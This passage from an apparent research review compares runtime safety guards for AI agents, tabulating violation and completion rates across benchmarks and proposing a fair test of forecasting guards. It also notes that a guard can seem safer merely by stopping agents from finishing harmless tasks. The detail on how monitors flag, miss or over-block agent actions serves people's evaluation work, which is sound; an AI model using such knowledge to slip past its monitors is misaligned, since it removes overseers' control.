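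ProbGuard relied on more information than AgentSpec. Its developers had recorded runs and the benchmark's own description of the unsafe state, from which they could generate the safety requirement automatically. AgentSpec's rules have to be written by a person. An operator with a new kind of task would have neither the runs nor the description, so ProbGuard's advantage could disappear.

The comparison may also understate how well ProbGuard can work, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested re-prompting only at the strictest threshold, where alarms are most frequent. With a more lenient threshold, the robot might have finished more tasks while remaining safer than with AgentSpec. The researchers conclude that ProbGuard needs better warnings and a better way of getting the agent to reconsider.

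### The most closely matched comparison

Xiong and colleagues compared VANGUARD, their forecasting guard, with other versions of the same guard, which removes many of the differences between rival systems. When they trained it without forecasting, the share of unsafe runs roughly doubled and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Forecasting therefore reduced harm without reducing the ordinary work the agent completed, a loss that makes many other safety gains hard to interpret.

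This is stronger evidence for forecasting than SafePred outperforming HarmonyGuard, because VANGUARD was compared with a close copy of itself, but each version was trained only once. Writing a forecast also gives the guard more text in which to reason before its verdict. Testing a version that writes an equally long analysis of the steps so far, without looking ahead, would show whether the forecast itself made the difference.

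A guard can also do very well without forecasting. PROACT-Agent, the prefix classifier, stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks in its own test and reduced successful attacks by more than VANGUARD did with the same agent model. But the two teams ran different sets of attacks, so the results don't show which guard is better.

The table lists the direct comparisons discussed so far. Each result shows the forecasting guard first and the method it was compared with second. A dash marks a missing figure.

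| Forecasting guard | Opponent | Test | Tasks or runs with a violation | Tasks completed | Cost of forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | HarmonyGuard | OS-Harm, all 100 tasks | 1% / 7% | 35% / 24% | 56% more tokens, similar time |
| SafePred | HarmonyGuard | OS-Harm, 44 long-term tasks | 0% / 7% | 25% / 7% | – |
| SafePred | HarmonyGuard | WASP | 2.4% / 7.1% | 97.6% / 76.2% | – |
| ProbGuard, re-prompting | AgentSpec | Household robot | 14.1% / 19.8% | 47.7% / 59.4% | – |
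| ProbGuard, stopping when the estimated risk exceeds 10% | AgentSpec | Household robot | 2.6% / 19.8% | 10.4% / 59.4% | 12% fewer tokens on average with stopping |
| ProbGuard, stopping when the estimated risk exceeds 50% | AgentSpec | Household robot | 21.4% / 19.8% | 41.1% / 59.4% | 12% fewer tokens on average with stopping |
| VANGUARD | Best of six other guards | AgentDojo | 5.4% / 6.2% | 68% / – | – |
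| VANGUARD | Best of six other guards | LPS-Bench, planning with late harm | 7.5% / 32.3% | – | – |
| VANGUARD | Same guard trained without forecasting | Three benchmarks | 7.2% / 14.9% | 68.0% / 52.6% (AgentDojo only) | – |

The forecasting guard had fewer violations in every row but one. It also had more completions in the comparisons with HarmonyGuard and VANGUARD's own reduced version, but fewer in the comparison with AgentSpec. The trade-offs therefore depend on the design, and no row isolates the effect of forecasting from the other differences between the guards.

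### A fair test

A fair test would compare versions of one guard that differ only in how far they look ahead. The versions below would use the same language model, written policies and record of the run. None of the studies above has carried out this proposed test in full.

| Version | What the guard asks its model |
|---|---|
| Action check | Does this action break a rule, given everything that has happened so far? |
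| Next-state forecast | What will this action cause, and does the result break a rule? |
| Long-range forecast | What is the rest of the run likely to lead to, and does that break a rule? |
| Random control | Nothing: it blocks as often as the long-range version, but at random steps |

A fair test of forecasting has to let the action check read the same earlier steps and background records as the forecasting guard. Otherwise, the test would measure the value of seeing that history rather than of forecasting. In LatentRiskBench, an evaluator with access to this history caught nearly all the violations without forecasting.

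The random control addresses the problem that the inverted forecasts exposed. If blocking at random steps improves the safety score almost as much as a forecast does, most of the improvement comes from the agent doing less. Each run should also be classified as completed safely, completed with a violation, unfinished but safe, or unfinished with a violation. If a guard makes the agent safer only by stopping it from acting, most runs will be unfinished but safe, and few will be completed safely.

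Every version should allow the same number of retries and the same chance to revise the plan. Explaining a refusal affects how many tasks an agent can finish, so the researchers should run each version twice, once with unexplained refusals and once with explained ones.

To compare guards fairly, evaluators need to set each guard's threshold on separate harmless runs so that every guard flags the same share of them, say 5%. Otherwise a guard can look safer just by raising more alarms. Evaluators still have to count lost tasks in live runs, because the break-even formula depends on how often an alarm spoils a run that would have succeeded, and that can differ between guards with the same false-alarm rate.

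SafePred used 56% more tokens per task than HarmonyGuard. The comparison should also include a version of the action check that uses as many tokens as the long-range forecast, for instance by judging each action several times and taking a vote. This would show whether the extra tokens are better used for forecasting or for checking each action more carefully.

Suppose the action check leaves violations in 7% of runs, as HarmonyGuard did on OS-Harm, and forecasting halves that to 3.5%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 640 independent runs per guard. Chen and colleagues had 44 tasks with long-term risks. Repeating each task 15 times would give 660 runs, but they wouldn't be independent, because runs of the same task tend to go wrong in the same way.

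Evaluators have to wait until delayed harm could have appeared before they score a run. After the Python upgrade, a program should start the other services on the machine and check that they still work. After a log clean-up, it should try to retrieve the records that an auditor would need. Tests like these are also more reliable than the language model that Chen and colleagues used to judge policy violations, since that model may miss the same violations as the guard.

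The evaluation should then split the results into three groups: harm visible in the proposed action, harm that depends on earlier steps, and harm that arises only from later ones. A long-range forecast should have its largest advantage over an action check in the third group. If it did better only in the first two, the gain would come from closer analysis of the proposed action and the steps before it, which an action check could do with less computation.
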